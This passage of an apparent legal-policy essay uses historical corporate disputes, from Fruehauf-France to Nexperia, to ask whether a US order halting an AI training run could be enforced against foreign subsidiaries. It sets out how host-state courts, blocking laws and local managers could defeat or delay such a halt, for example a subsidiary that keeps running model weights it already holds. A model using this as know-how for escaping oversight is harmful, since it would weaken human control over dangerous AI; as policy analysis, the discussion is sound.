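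The Paris court held that a judge deciding whether to appoint an administrator should put the company's interest before the personal interests of particular shareholders, even if they hold the majority. Corcoran notes that the court also gave weight to employment. The US penalties threatened Fruehauf in Detroit, whereas Fruehauf-France would have had to pay damages to Berliet and find a new customer for much of its exports. The court did not have to decide whether the United States had the right to regulate French companies.

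The parent might have done better if it had made a binding promise to cover any damages Berliet could claim for the cancellation. This would have removed the most immediate threat to Fruehauf-France, though not the loss of the customer. The French directors would then have found it harder to show that the company needed rescuing.

An AI case would also differ from the Fruehauf case because finishing the work might itself be dangerous. Since 2019 the French Civil Code has required companies to be managed in their own interest while considering the social and environmental issues of their activity. If the parent had good evidence that a model could cause serious harm, a French court might well conclude that stopping was in the subsidiary's interest, regardless of how many jobs were lost.

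### Whether a French court would do it again

A French judge can still appoint a provisional administrator in urgent proceedings, but only in exceptional circumstances. Article 873 of the Code of Civil Procedure gives the president of a commercial court a general power to prevent imminent damage. CREDA (2022), the business-law research centre of the Paris chamber of commerce, notes that France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation, has added its own conditions for appointing provisional administrators. The applicant must normally show that the company can no longer function properly and is in imminent danger.

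In December 2002, the Paris Court of Appeal held that a group subsidiary's economic and financial difficulties were not enough to justify appointing a provisional administrator, according to *Conditions de nomination d'un administrateur provisoire* (2003), a note in a French banking-law journal. The court also required irregularities that endangered the company, or misconduct by its managers that could harm the company's interest.

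A French AI company whose board was evenly split over a US halt order might meet this standard if a large contract was due soon. A company that had decided to pause, and could afford to, probably would not. The local directors would need evidence that the parent's instruction threatened the company's survival, not just its profits for the year.

Minority directors can also challenge the board's decision. Business Law Today's *Abuse of Power* describes a recent ruling in which the Cour de cassation said that a board decision is abusive if it is contrary to the company's interest and benefits only certain people, such as particular directors or shareholders. A court can annul such a decision. A vote to stop a training run purely to save the Delaware parent from a fine might be abusive. The vote would be much harder to annul if the minutes showed that the French company would otherwise lose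 the parent's funding, or that the board had read the safety evidence and found it convincing.

### How much a subsidiary may sacrifice for its group

French law lets a company bear some costs for its group. The rule comes from *Rozenblum*, a criminal case that the Cour de cassation (1985) decided on 4 February 1985. Between 1977 and 1980, Rozenblum and his legal adviser had used more than 11.5 million francs from several property companies to prop up unrelated businesses in which they had interests, including a furniture shop, a travel agency and a hairdressing firm. Some of the property companies had lost most or all of their capital. The men argued that all the businesses formed one group, so the transfers were not a misuse of company assets.

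The court rejected the argument and upheld their suspended prison sentences, but it also explained when such a defence could succeed. The support must serve a common economic, social or financial interest, judged against a policy for the whole group. The company giving it must get something in return, and the support must not upset the balance between the companies' commitments or exceed what that company can afford.

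These conditions concern financial support, and stopping a training run gives the parent no money. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the managers acted in bad faith. Still, the conditions are a useful guide to what a French board can safely accept. The group would help show a common interest by adopting a written policy that every company in it will pause when a regulator finds a serious danger, and by applying that policy to the parent's own projects as well as the subsidiary's.

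The requirement that the subsidiary receive something in return is harder to satisfy. The parent could offer to pay the subsidiary's wages and rent during the pause, or guarantee it access to the group's next model. Fruehauf's instruction would probably have failed this requirement, because it exposed the French subsidiary to more than five million francs in damages with no promise of compensation.

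The limit on what the subsidiary can afford would rule out some halts. A French subsidiary in the same position as the English company from the earlier example could afford the 135-day pause but not a permanent halt. Its board would still have to ask what the company was getting in return for the pause, whereas the board of a solvent English company could follow the parent's special resolution without asking this.

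### What Washington did next

By most accounts, the US Treasury accepted that Fruehauf had lost control of its subsidiary and took no further action. Corcoran found no evidence that anyone in the United States tried to prosecute the parent, its officers or its shareholders, although the sale plainly broke the Treasury's rules.

The parent had a good defence. The Act carried penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, but only for wilful violations. Fruehauf had told its subsidiary to cancel the sale, and the American side had fought the administrator's appointment on appeal. Prosecutors would have found it hard to argue that the parent wilfully made a sale that a French court had ordered over its objections.

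The Treasury also had reasons to avoid a trial. Corcoran thought that the Treasury's policy of holding American shareholders responsible for a subsidiary's sales went further than the regulations allowed, and no court had ruled on it. American parent companies usually complied without a court case because they feared bad publicity and the loss of government contracts. The Treasury's decision not to prosecute Fruehauf is therefore only weak evidence that losing control of a subsidiary is a legal defence.

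The United States later relaxed the rules without giving up its claim to jurisdiction. In December 1969 it authorised most non-strategic trade with China by foreign companies, including American-owned ones (Corcoran, *The Trading with the Enemy Act*). The authorisation did not cover people who normally lived in the United States, even if they were directors of the foreign company. An American executive on a French board could still have risked prosecution over a sale that the company itself was free to make.

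If a French court took over the Delaware parent's AI subsidiary, the parent would want to show the same good faith as Fruehauf. It should have clearly told the subsidiary to stop, opposed the administrator's appointment and promptly told US officials what had happened. A parent that privately encouraged the French directors to sue would be in a much worse position.

Losing control of the subsidiary would also not excuse the parent for continuing to help it. Fruehauf-France could build trailers in its own factory, so the administrator could complete the order without its American parent's help. If an AI subsidiary depended on model weights held on the parent's servers, a French court would struggle to make the parent supply them against a US order.

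### If the parent owned every share

The dispute might never have reached a court without the three French directors and the French investors who owned a third of the shares. If the Delaware parent owned all of its French subsidiary, no minority investor could complain that the majority was sacrificing the company, and the parent could fill the board with its own executives. Many wholly owned French subsidiaries are simplified joint-stock companies (SAS), whose articles determine who manages the company and how the shareholder can remove them. A well-advised parent would have used the articles to give itself the right to dismiss the president immediately.

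A French manager who objected might still get to court before the parent dismissed him. Employees' representatives could also delay a halt, because French employers must consult them before major decisions about how the company is run, and courts have suspended decisions when employers did not. In an emergency the representatives can ask a court to appoint someone to convene a shareholders' meeting, but this would achieve little when the parent is the only shareholder. A customer such as Berliet could sue for damages or for performance of its contract, but would probably struggle to have an administrator appointed.

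Managers could still be prosecuted for acts the parent approved. Misusing a company's assets is a crime in France, and a victim's consent is no defence in criminal law, according to teaching material from UNJF, a French online law school. A sole shareholder's approval would therefore not protect managers who stripped the subsidiary of its assets for the parent's benefit. But merely pausing a training run would be very unlikely to lead to a prosecution.

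The French state could also intervene by ordering the subsidiary to perform its contracts, as it did in the 1982 pipeline dispute. A Dutch court intervened in 2025 by removing a chipmaker from its Chinese owner's control.

Most subsidiaries never reached a confrontation. In 1958 Alcan, a Canadian aluminium producer, turned down a Chinese order worth a million dollars. Americans owned most of its shares, but the shares were so widely held that it was doubtful whether the US rules covered Alcan. According to Corcoran, it refused the order because it feared losing sales in the United States. A Canadian MP later read out letters from several American-owned companies that had also declined Chinese business. Fruehauf-France was unusual because it had already signed a contract, and its customer would not let it withdraw quietly.

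Corcoran suggested that host states could require American-owned companies to have a substantial minority of local shareholders, who would act as "watchdogs" against foreign instructions. But he noted that these shareholders might not know about individual orders, and that a parent could organise its business so that foreign orders never reached the subsidiary. An AI developer could similarly sign the computing leases and customer contracts itself, leaving the subsidiary with few commitments for a local court to enforce.

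### The Cuban locomotives, 1974

In Canada nine years later, the directors of another American-controlled company defied the US government without needing a court's help. MLW-Worthington, a Montreal locomotive builder, had a $13 million contract to supply Cuba. The US embargo on Cuba did not directly cover foreign subsidiaries, partly because Canada had objected so strongly to the China rules. But it barred American officials of those subsidiaries from allowing them to trade with Cuba without a Treasury licence.

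Canada asked for a licence in February 1974. Under a 1958 understanding, Washington would license sales of non-strategic goods that only American-owned firms in Canada could make, if the sale mattered to the Canadian economy. It had done so eleven times, but for much smaller sales. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger and Shultz advised President Nixon to approve the sale. They warned that Quebec had serious unemployment and that a new Canadian law on foreign investment permitted reprisals against American companies, but Nixon refused.

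By the middle of May, the subsidiary's directors had voted to go ahead anyway. According to later accounts, the Canadian directors outvoted the Americans, although the official US summary does not record how the votes split. If those accounts are right, the American directors could oppose the sale, as US law required, and still lose. At Fruehauf-France, the Americans had a majority on the board, so the French directors had to go to court.

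A US halt order that bound only American citizens would have the same gap. If the English subsidiary's board had three British directors and two Americans, the Americans could vote to stop the training run and still be outvoted. The Delaware parent would then have to rely on its powers as a shareholder.

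## How subsidiaries acted between two governments in the 1982 pipeline dispute

In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and France and Britain responded with orders of their own. Dresser France, an American-owned subsidiary, faced conflicting orders from the United States and France and obeyed the French one. The local directors in the Fruehauf and Cuban locomotive disputes, by contrast, had defied US trade rules without a formal order from their own governments.

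### How the ban reached Europe

The pipeline was to carry gas from Siberia to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan punished the Soviet Union for its part by banning exports of American pipeline equipment. European manufacturers could still use parts they already had or could make themselves, so on 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban. According to Perlow (1983), in *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*, the new rules covered exports by foreign subsidiaries of US companies, even if the goods had no American content. They also covered goods that foreign companies made under licence from US firms, including goods they had already contracted to sell.

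The 1982 rules bound the European companies directly, like a halt order addressed to the English company as well as its Delaware parent. In the Fruehauf case, the US Treasury had put pressure on the parent in Detroit to control its French subsidiary. The Commerce Department estimated that the 1982 rules affected about seven subsidiaries and 13 licensees. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that companies in France, Britain, Italy and West Germany had defied the ban by October.

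### The compressors at Le Havre

Dresser France made compressors, which push gas along a pipeline. A Liechtenstein company owned by Dresser Industries, a Delaware corporation based in Dallas, held almost all its shares (Appleton, 1984, *Dresser Industries*). Dresser France had agreed to supply 21 compressors for the pipeline, using technology that its American parent had licensed to it in 1976. It had finished three before the June ban, after which it stopped production.

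On 22 July the French prime minister's office announced that French companies must honour their pipeline contracts. On 23 August the government issued a requisition order requiring Dresser France to deliver the three finished compressors and build the other 18. The Battalion's *Company defies Reagan to load parts for Soviets* (1982) reported that the order relied on a 1938 law and that the factory resumed work the next day. Employees who disobeyed risked civil and criminal penalties. The company still held back the shipment for three days while diplomats looked for a compromise, according to Papers Past's *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*. The compressors left Le Havre on 26 August, after French police supervised the loading.

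Two hours later the Commerce Department applied for an order temporarily denying Dresser France all US export privileges, and obtained it the same day. The order covered technical data as well as goods, so Dresser France could no longer lawfully receive engineering data from its parent. A similar order against an English AI subsidiary would cut it off from American chips and its parent's model weights.

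Twelve days later the department narrowed the order to oil and gas equipment and technology. According to Perlow, US officials feared that a broad ban would severely damage John Brown, a struggling British turbine maker that was also about to defy the embargo, and embarrass Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher. The Commerce Secretary estimated that the orders against Dresser France, John Brown and two other European companies would cost American suppliers about $600 million in sales.

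Dresser Industries and Dresser France sued the Commerce Department together on 23 August, the day of the French order. Within days, Judge Thomas Flannery cleared the way for penalties, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* (1982). The court later refused a temporary restraining order and, on 4 November, a preliminary injunction. Appleton points out that neither refusal decided whether the United States had jurisdiction over a French subsidiary. The court considered only whether the companies qualified for emergency relief, which depended partly on how likely they were to win and whether they would suffer irreparable harm.

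On 13 November Reagan lifted the controls and said the Europeans had agreed to restrict credit to the Soviet Union. Three hours later France denied being party to any such agreement. With the controls lifted, the lawsuit no longer had a purpose and ended without a ruling on jurisdiction. A parent's challenge to a short-lived AI halt order could end the same way.

### Whether Dresser resisted in good faith

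At first, Dresser Industries behaved much as Fruehauf had. Perlow says the US government's instructions reached Dresser France through its parent, and the factory's stoppage suggests that Dresser France followed them. In September, *The pipeline quagmire*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, argued that the parent had complied with US law by issuing those instructions.

After the French order, the parent's conduct was harder to defend. The two companies relied on foreign sovereign compulsion, the doctrine that a company should not be punished for what another state forced it to do. The US government replied that Dresser France had not shown that it tried to get out of the order. It also accused Dresser France of encouraging the French government, in bad faith, to issue the order. The court never decided whether the accusation was true.

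The US government's evidence of control included testimony from the president of Dresser's compressor group, the division that included Dresser France. He testified that he could order the subsidiary to obey or disobey the French requisition, and he chose to disregard the American controls. Although Dresser France's formal shareholder was in Liechtenstein, the head of a product division could make the decision. US officials could use similar evidence against the Delaware parent. If its head of research normally decides what the English company trains, the parent would struggle to show that the English board had carried on against the parent's wishes.

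However, instructing staff to defy the requisition would have exposed French employees to prosecution. It seems unreasonable to expect a parent to prove its good faith that way, and the compulsion defence would mean little if a parent could rely on it only after telling its staff to break local law.

The accusation that Dresser France had sought the order is more serious, because a company cannot fairly complain of compulsion that it arranged. The US Supreme Court had drawn a similar distinction in *Société Internationale v Rogers* (1958), where a Swiss company could not produce bank records without breaking Swiss law. The court refused to dismiss the company's claim merely because it had failed to produce the records, since it had made genuine efforts to do so. A company that had deliberately sought the legal obstacle would have had a much weaker case.

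Telling the host government about a halt order is not bad faith in itself, and the parent may need to do so to find out whether local law allows the subsidiary to stop. But the parent should make clear, as Fruehauf did, that it wants the work to stop. If a British minister then forbids the English subsidiary to comply, the parent should ask the minister to lift the ban and consider challenging it in court. Dresser might have had grounds to challenge the French requisition, since opposition politicians in France were already saying that it could be illegal.

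Dresser was entitled to test the US rules in an American court. But by suing jointly with its subsidiary, the parent sided with the company it was supposed to restrain, whereas Fruehauf's side had fought the French directors in court. If the Delaware parent thinks a halt order is unlawful, it would be safer suing alone and continuing to tell the English company to stop until it wins the case. Good faith may matter even more today, because some later US sanctions laws penalise the parent for what its foreign subsidiary does.

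### Whether owning the shares gives a state jurisdiction

In August 1982 the European Community sent Washington a detailed legal objection (European Community, 1982). The Community argued that a state may normally regulate what happens on its own territory and what its own nationals do elsewhere, and that a company formed in Europe did not become American just because it had American shareholders or an American parent. It relied on *Barcelona Traction* (1970), in which the International Court of Justice said that the traditional tests of a company's nationality were where it was incorporated and where it had its registered office.

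The Community also objected to US rules that encouraged foreign companies to accept American export controls in private contracts. It argued that a company's consent could not take away its government's right to object. A British government might say the same about the English company's agreement to follow US halt orders, so the agreement would not protect the directors from a blocking law.

In the Dresser case, the US government replied that jurisdiction should depend on "the realities of actual control", not on formalities. It argued that the United States could treat Dresser France as one of its nationals because Dresser Industries owned and controlled it. The government added that if Congress had authorised the controls, American courts had to apply them even if they conflicted with international law. *Barcelona Traction* did not settle the matter, because the International Court of Justice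 had also said in that case that no absolute test had found general acceptance. The case also concerned which state could bring an international claim for a company, not which state could regulate it.

The American position was hard to reconcile with how the United States treated foreign-owned companies at home. In the same month as the extended ban, the US Supreme Court held in *Sumitomo v Avagliano* that a Japanese group's wholly owned subsidiary was an American company because it was incorporated in New York. The case note *Dresser Industries, Inc. v. Baldridge* (1983) points out that a treaty with France also required each country to treat companies formed under the other's law as the other's companies.

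The United States might have a better argument for an AI halt than it did in 1982, because it might not need to rely on ownership. Some states claim jurisdiction over foreign acts that threaten their security (the protective principle) or cause direct and substantial harm on their territory (the effects doctrine). The European Community said that neither applied to the pipeline controls, because Washington had based them on foreign policy instead of national security, and compressors in Siberia caused no direct harm in the United States. But if an AI model could help someone attack American hospitals or power grids, it would make little difference whether the developer trained it in London or California. The host state could still dispute how dangerous the model was, so the US government would need to share its evidence.

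### The Dutch judgment against Sensor

Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American group, tried to obey the US embargo and lost in court. According to Quimbee, it had agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground. The contract named the Soviet Union as the destination, and Sensor refused to deliver because of the embargo. The buyer sued in The Hague, and on 17 September 1982 the court ordered Sensor to deliver.

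In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*, the court found that neither American ownership, the protective principle nor the effects doctrine justified applying the ban to a Dutch company. Dutch choice-of-law rules therefore gave the court no reason to let the ban override the contract. Appleton reads the judgment as allowing the United States to use the protective principle against American-owned subsidiaries only if its national security or creditworthiness was at stake.

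The French government needed a requisition to compel performance, but an ordinary customer compelled Sensor to perform through a legal claim, without any order from a Dutch minister. A Dutch AI subsidiary that suspended a service because of a US halt order could face a similar claim. Its defence would be stronger than Sensor's if the order were based on a genuine security threat, but contracts that allow suspension when any government orders the group to stop would be safer.

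Dutch courts are more receptive when the sanctions are the EU's. Pinsent Masons describes a more recent ruling in which a Dutch court backed the decision of Boskalis LLC, a Dutch company's Russian subsidiary, to end a contract to dredge the seabed for a gas terminal in Russia, because performing it would have breached EU sanctions. Boskalis LLC was also following the rules of its parent's home state, but a court in that state heard the case. A technology group therefore has good reason to consider which country's courts its subsidiaries' contracts name.

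### Britain's directions to John Brown

Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which ministers had introduced mainly to resist other countries' attempts to impose their economic policies on Britain, according to Hansard (1981). On 30 June 1982 the government made an order applying section 1 of the Act to the US pipeline rules, but the order did not itself forbid anyone to comply with them. On 2 August Lord Cockfield, the Trade Secretary, directed four named companies not to obey the embargo (Hansard 1982).

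John Brown Engineering, the best known of the four, had a $104 million contract for turbines. It was a licensee, not a subsidiary, of General Electric, the American company that designed the turbines. General Electric could withhold parts or try to enforce the licence, but it could not pass a shareholder resolution or replace John Brown's directors. In September John Brown shipped six turbines containing General Electric rotors, and the Commerce Department issued a denial order against it.

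The case is therefore a poor guide to what a parent can do. The other directions are closer to the AI example, because two of them went to Smith International (North Sea) and Baker Oil Tools (United Kingdom), which bore the names of American oil-equipment groups. The British government was apparently willing to direct American-owned subsidiaries as well as independent companies.

The British directions were also narrower than the French requisition. France ordered Dresser France to build and deliver compressors, whereas Britain forbade companies to comply with the US rules, and what they had to deliver still depended on their contracts. An English AI company under a similar direction could presumably still stop a training run for its own reasons, such as a fault in the model. Its directors would find it hard to prove that the fault was the reason if they first discussed it on the day the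 US order arrived.

### Could a host state block an AI halt?

European governments had little reason to fear the compressors, and failed contracts would have hurt them. One German supplier, AEG-Kanis, stood to lose a DM 650 million contract, which put more than 1,000 jobs at risk. A host government might be much less willing to force a company to keep training an AI model that could also endanger the host country's citizens. It would have more reason to intervene if it thought the US order was meant to help American competitors, or if the halt would shut down a service its hospitals depended on.

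To use Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act against a US order, the minister would first have to decide that the order was a measure "for regulating or controlling international trade", the wording used in the UK Government's *The Protection of Trading Interests (Us Reexport Control) Order 1982* (1982). The measure must also threaten British trading interests by affecting what people doing business in Britain do outside the United States. A US licence requirement for sharing model weights with foreigners would probably qualify. An order to stop all training everywhere looks more like a safety rule, but it might still qualify because the Act defines trade to include any business activity. Britain has also used the Act against measures other than export bans, including American competition law in the UK Government's *The Protection of Trading Interests (US Antitrust Measures) Order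 1983* (1983). A court would probably give the minister considerable leeway.

A direction would have limited force against the Delaware parent. The penalty for disobeying is a fine, and a foreign company does not commit the offence by acting outside the UK. The parent could therefore still withdraw its own weights and other inputs, even while the direction prevented the English directors from stopping the run to comply with the US order.

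In 1982, Britain issued its directions 45 days after Reagan's announcement, and France requisitioned Dresser France's services after 66 days. At that pace, a 45-day provisional order under the July text of the FRONTIER Act could expire before a government responded. A British minister could act faster in an emergency, because Britain needs only an order and a direction, not a new Act.

France revised its requisition powers in 2023. The government can requisition companies' services on several grounds, including to counter a threat to activities essential to the life of the nation. An unfinished model would probably not meet that test, but an AI system that kept emergency services running might.

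The EU's blocking statute, a 1996 regulation, forbids EU companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex. Kneppelhout's *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2021) explains that the EU expanded the list after President Trump restored US sanctions on Iran in 2018. The expanded list covered American measures on Cuba and Iran. The statute does not automatically cover other foreign laws, so the European Commission would have to add the US halt law. The European Parliament and the member states normally have two months to object to an addition, and the 2018 change took effect two months after the Commission adopted it.

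If the EU did list a halt law, a subsidiary's reasons for stopping would matter. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), a German telephone company had ended its contracts with an Iranian bank without giving a reason. The EU's Court of Justice held that the company did not have to give one in advance, but that it would have to prove it had acted for another reason if the evidence suggested at first sight that it was complying with the listed US sanctions. A French or German AI subsidiary would therefore need its own safety assessment, preferably made before the US order. It could also ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests.

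China's commerce ministry issued blocking rules in January 2021 that let it prohibit compliance with foreign measures. As issued, the rules concern measures that unjustifiably stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country. They would apply more clearly to a US order forbidding a Chinese subsidiary to supply its model to customers in Brazil than to an order to stop a training run in Shanghai. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which China passed later that year, forbids organisations to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or organisations, whether or not the measures affect business with third countries. A halt that applied equally to the parent's work in California would be harder to call discriminatory than one that stopped only the Chinese subsidiary.

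## Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary refuses its head office, 2025 to 2026

On 18 October 2025 the Chinese arm of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia told its staff that they could refuse instructions from abroad. No known Chinese order required its local managers to disobey, yet a year later the Dutch head office still had no control over companies it owned almost entirely. Dresser France, by contrast, openly broke with the US embargo in 1982 only after the French government requisitioned its services.

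### Two parents, two losses of control

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. It produces most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to Asia, where its factories cut them into chips, which they package and test. Before the dispute, about 70 per cent of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

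Nexperia, a Dutch company, has a Chinese parent and Chinese subsidiaries. The parent, Wingtech, is an electronics company listed in Shanghai that paid more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) for full ownership between 2018 and 2020 (Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026)). It holds the shares through Yuching, a Hong Kong company. Nexperia's head office in Nijmegen owns the subsidiaries in China.

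In October 2025 a Dutch court took control of Nexperia from Wingtech, and within two weeks Nexperia's head office had lost control of its Chinese companies. The Dutch case shows that a host-state court can take control from a foreign parent even when the parent owns every share. The head office's loss is closer to the AI example, because local managers refused a foreign parent's instructions.

### The minister's order and the court's measures

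On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economy minister, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used this way before (Hennis 2025, *Nexperia*). The order barred Nexperia and 30 entities around the world from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year (Yicai Global, *Wingtech Hasn't Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov't Lifting Order*). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the Act sets no criteria for using these powers, which seems to leave the minister wide discretion.

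Karremans explained his reasons to parliament two weeks later, in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He accused Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned. The order let the minister block harmful decisions, but ordinary production was to continue.

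Wingtech lost control through a separate case. On 1 October some of Zhang's fellow directors, acting in Nexperia's name, petitioned the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. It intervened within hours without hearing Zhang or Wingtech, which Hennis says it had never done before. After a hearing, it confirmed Zhang's suspension on 7 October, provided for a temporary director with a casting vote, and placed all but one of Yuching's shares under an administrator. Yuching still owns the shares but no longer has a majority of the votes.

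The minister suspended his order on 19 November, after China had begun allowing exports of Nexperia's chips again. Nexperia still had to tell him about any transfers of equipment or knowledge between its sites. Wingtech did not regain control, because the court's measures stayed in force. It appealed a week later, arguing that decisions taken "in a single day" were procedurally flawed, according to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*.

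### The company's interest in Dutch law

The Enterprise Chamber acted under the Dutch inquiry procedure, which has two main stages. In the first, the court decides whether there are valid reasons to doubt that a company is being run properly, and if there are, it can appoint investigators. In the second, it can dismiss directors or annul decisions if the investigators' report shows mismanagement. It can also impose temporary measures during the proceedings if the company's condition or the investigation requires them.

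Since 2013 a Dutch company has been able to request an inquiry into itself. Trade unions and shareholders with a large enough stake can also apply. Nexperia had no minority shareholders, but a few directors were enough to bring the case, and the works council joined it. Fruehauf's opponents in 1965 included French investors who owned a third of the subsidiary.

Dutch directors must serve the interest of the company and its business. In *Cancun* (2014), the Dutch Supreme Court said that this interest usually lies in the business's lasting success. The articles of a private company, or BV, can require its board to follow the shareholder's instructions, but the board must refuse an instruction that conflicts with the company's interest. The directors of a solvent English company would normally have to obey a lawful special resolution even if they thought it bad for the business.

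According to Hennis, the court suspended Zhang for two main reasons. First, he had told Nexperia to order €200 million of products it did not need from a loss-making Chinese company that he controlled. Second, Nexperia had broken a promise to the Dutch state to set up a supervisory board with real powers, and Zhang had dismissed a fellow director and several senior managers. Obeying a foreign government was not among these reasons.

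The court's next ruling, on 11 February 2026, was more relevant to halt orders. It ordered a full investigation and kept the temporary measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, cites signs that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy "without internal consultation under the threat of upcoming sanctions". It also cites a carelessly handled conflict of interest.

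Suppose the Delaware parent owned a Dutch company that trains AI models, and one of the parent's Californian executives sat on the Dutch board. If that executive stopped a training run overnight to spare the parent US penalties, without consulting the other directors, those directors could make a similar complaint in Amsterdam. As in France, their case would be weaker if the board had properly discussed the safety evidence.

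Foreign pressure can also change what is good for the subsidiary. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named. On the day of the minister's order, the US government extended those restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company. Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) reports that American officials had told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption.

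Karremans said he had acted without instructions from any country, and the court said his order played no part in its February ruling. The court had commercial reasons to suspend Zhang. But losing American supplies would also have hurt Nexperia, so its directors could reasonably treat the US government's demands as relevant to the company's interest.

### How the Chinese companies stopped obeying

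On 4 October 2025 China responded to the minister's order by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Two weeks later the Chinese unit published its letter to staff on WeChat. Caixin's *Nexperia's China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025) described this as effectively decoupling the unit from its Dutch headquarters.

The letter told employees to follow instructions from Nexperia China. They had "the right to refuse" any outside instruction that the Chinese company's legal representative had not approved, even one sent through company email or Teams, according to an AFP report in The Standard. Refusing would not count as a breach of discipline. DIGITIMES adds that Nexperia China called itself an independent legal entity. Head office replied that Chinese staff were still being paid and had access to its systems.

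The Chinese unit also rejected an order to dismiss John Chang, a vice-president of global sales and marketing. It said the dismissal would break local company and labour law, according to 3DTested's *Nexperia China snubs Dutch HQ amid spat that threatens automotive production*. The labour law argument is plausible if the Chinese company employed him, since Chinese employers can normally dismiss staff only on grounds set by statute. That argument would not stop a parent from removing him from a group-wide role.

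In its *Update on company developments* (2025), Nexperia's head office also accused the Chinese managers of misappropriating the Chinese companies' seals, opening unauthorised bank accounts and telling customers to pay into them. It said they had refused to pay for wafers and had sent false information to customers, suppliers and employees.

Head office still owned the shares, but if this account is right, it had lost most of the practical means of running the business. The managers could use the seals to sign contracts and the new accounts to collect customers' money, and the letter gave employees a reason to keep working for them. On 27 November Nexperia published an open letter asking the leaders of its subsidiaries to negotiate, if necessary through a mediator.

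Head office also lost access to the Chinese companies' financial data, and a year after the break it was still getting no substantive reply to its requests (Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026)). Wingtech, Nexperia's owner, had a similar problem. Its auditor could not verify 57 per cent of its assets, most of them in Nexperia companies that Wingtech could not access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026).

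### Legal representatives and seals in China

Every Chinese company has a legal representative, a registered individual whose acts bind it. Under the revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, the representative must be a director or manager who carries out the company's affairs. If the representative signs a contract that the shareholder had forbidden, the company is still bound unless the other side knew, or should have known, of the restriction. The same law now covers foreign-owned companies. According to HKEX's *監管概覽*, a regulatory overview for investors, older foreign-owned companies had until 1 January 2025 to adapt their structures to it.

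The letter to staff therefore had a fairly strong legal basis. In China, as in England, an employee works for the local company, which has to authorise any instructions from a manager abroad.

The legal representative's own refusal to answer to the owner is much harder to justify. Under the Company Law, a sole shareholder can make decisions in writing without a meeting and can dismiss directors with immediate effect, although a director dismissed without good reason may claim compensation. The procedure for changing the legal representative is in the company's articles. The revised law has the new representative sign the application to register the change, to prevent the outgoing one from blocking it.

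In practice, registration authorities usually ask for the company's seal and business licence as well, and the managers resisting the change may have both. The shareholder can sue to recover them, but only a Chinese court can issue an order that local banks and officials will follow. Head office's open letter listed calls, emails, proposed meetings and formal demands for "performance of rights", but did not mention a lawsuit in China.

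In China, a company's seal usually serves as its signature. In 2019 guidance, the Supreme People's Court told judges to consider whether the person using the seal had authority, not only whether the seal was genuine. Taking a seal therefore does not make a manager's acts lawful. But a bank clerk or supplier has little reason to refuse a document that carries the right stamp and the registered representative's name.

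The Company Law also gives local managers an argument against harmful instructions. A controlling shareholder that instructs a director or senior manager to harm the company is jointly liable with that person. The rule also covers an "actual controller", which can include someone further up the ownership chain. If the Delaware parent ordered a Chinese AI subsidiary to stop work and left its creditors unpaid, the subsidiary's liquidator might sue both the parent and the manager who obeyed. At Nexperia, each side could accuse the other under this rule, because head office had stopped supplying wafers to the Chinese companies and Wingtech was accused of directing those companies to defy head office.

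### Cutting off the wafers

Head office still controlled the European factories, and from 26 October 2025 it stopped supplying wafers directly to the Dongguan plant, saying local managers had not kept to the agreed payment terms. In a letter to customers, the Chinese unit denied this and said head office owed the plant more than 1 billion yuan. 归泷 (2025) reprinted the letter in *安世中国:已建立充足的成品与在制品库存*.

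Both claims about money could be true. Dongguan bought wafers from Europe and did work for the rest of the group, so each side could owe the other. What each had to pay would depend on their contracts and on whether one debt could be set off against the other.

Head office offered to sell wafers directly to customers, and carmakers reportedly got around the cut-off by buying wafers in Europe and sending them to the Chinese plant themselves, according to Automotive Logistics. This let head office get paid without having to trust Dongguan, but it also kept the disobedient factory in business. It did not prevent every shortage, and Honda had to halt some production during the crisis, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

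Existing stocks also weakened the pressure from the cut-off. The Chinese unit said it had enough to fill orders until at least the end of the year, and head office estimated that the Chinese companies could continue for several months. By August 2026, less than 11 months after the cut-off, the Chinese unit had begun mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers (China Daily, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, 2026). Meanwhile, head office was expanding in Malaysia and the Philippines. The cut-off hurt both sides and gave each a reason to build a supply chain without the other.

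In a short halt, the stocks would matter more than the new suppliers. A factory with several months' supplies might keep running for most of a 135-day halt under the July text of the FRONTIER Act without receiving anything from its parent. An AI subsidiary that already has a copy of the model weights could keep running longer, because running the model does not consume them.

### Who broke the law?

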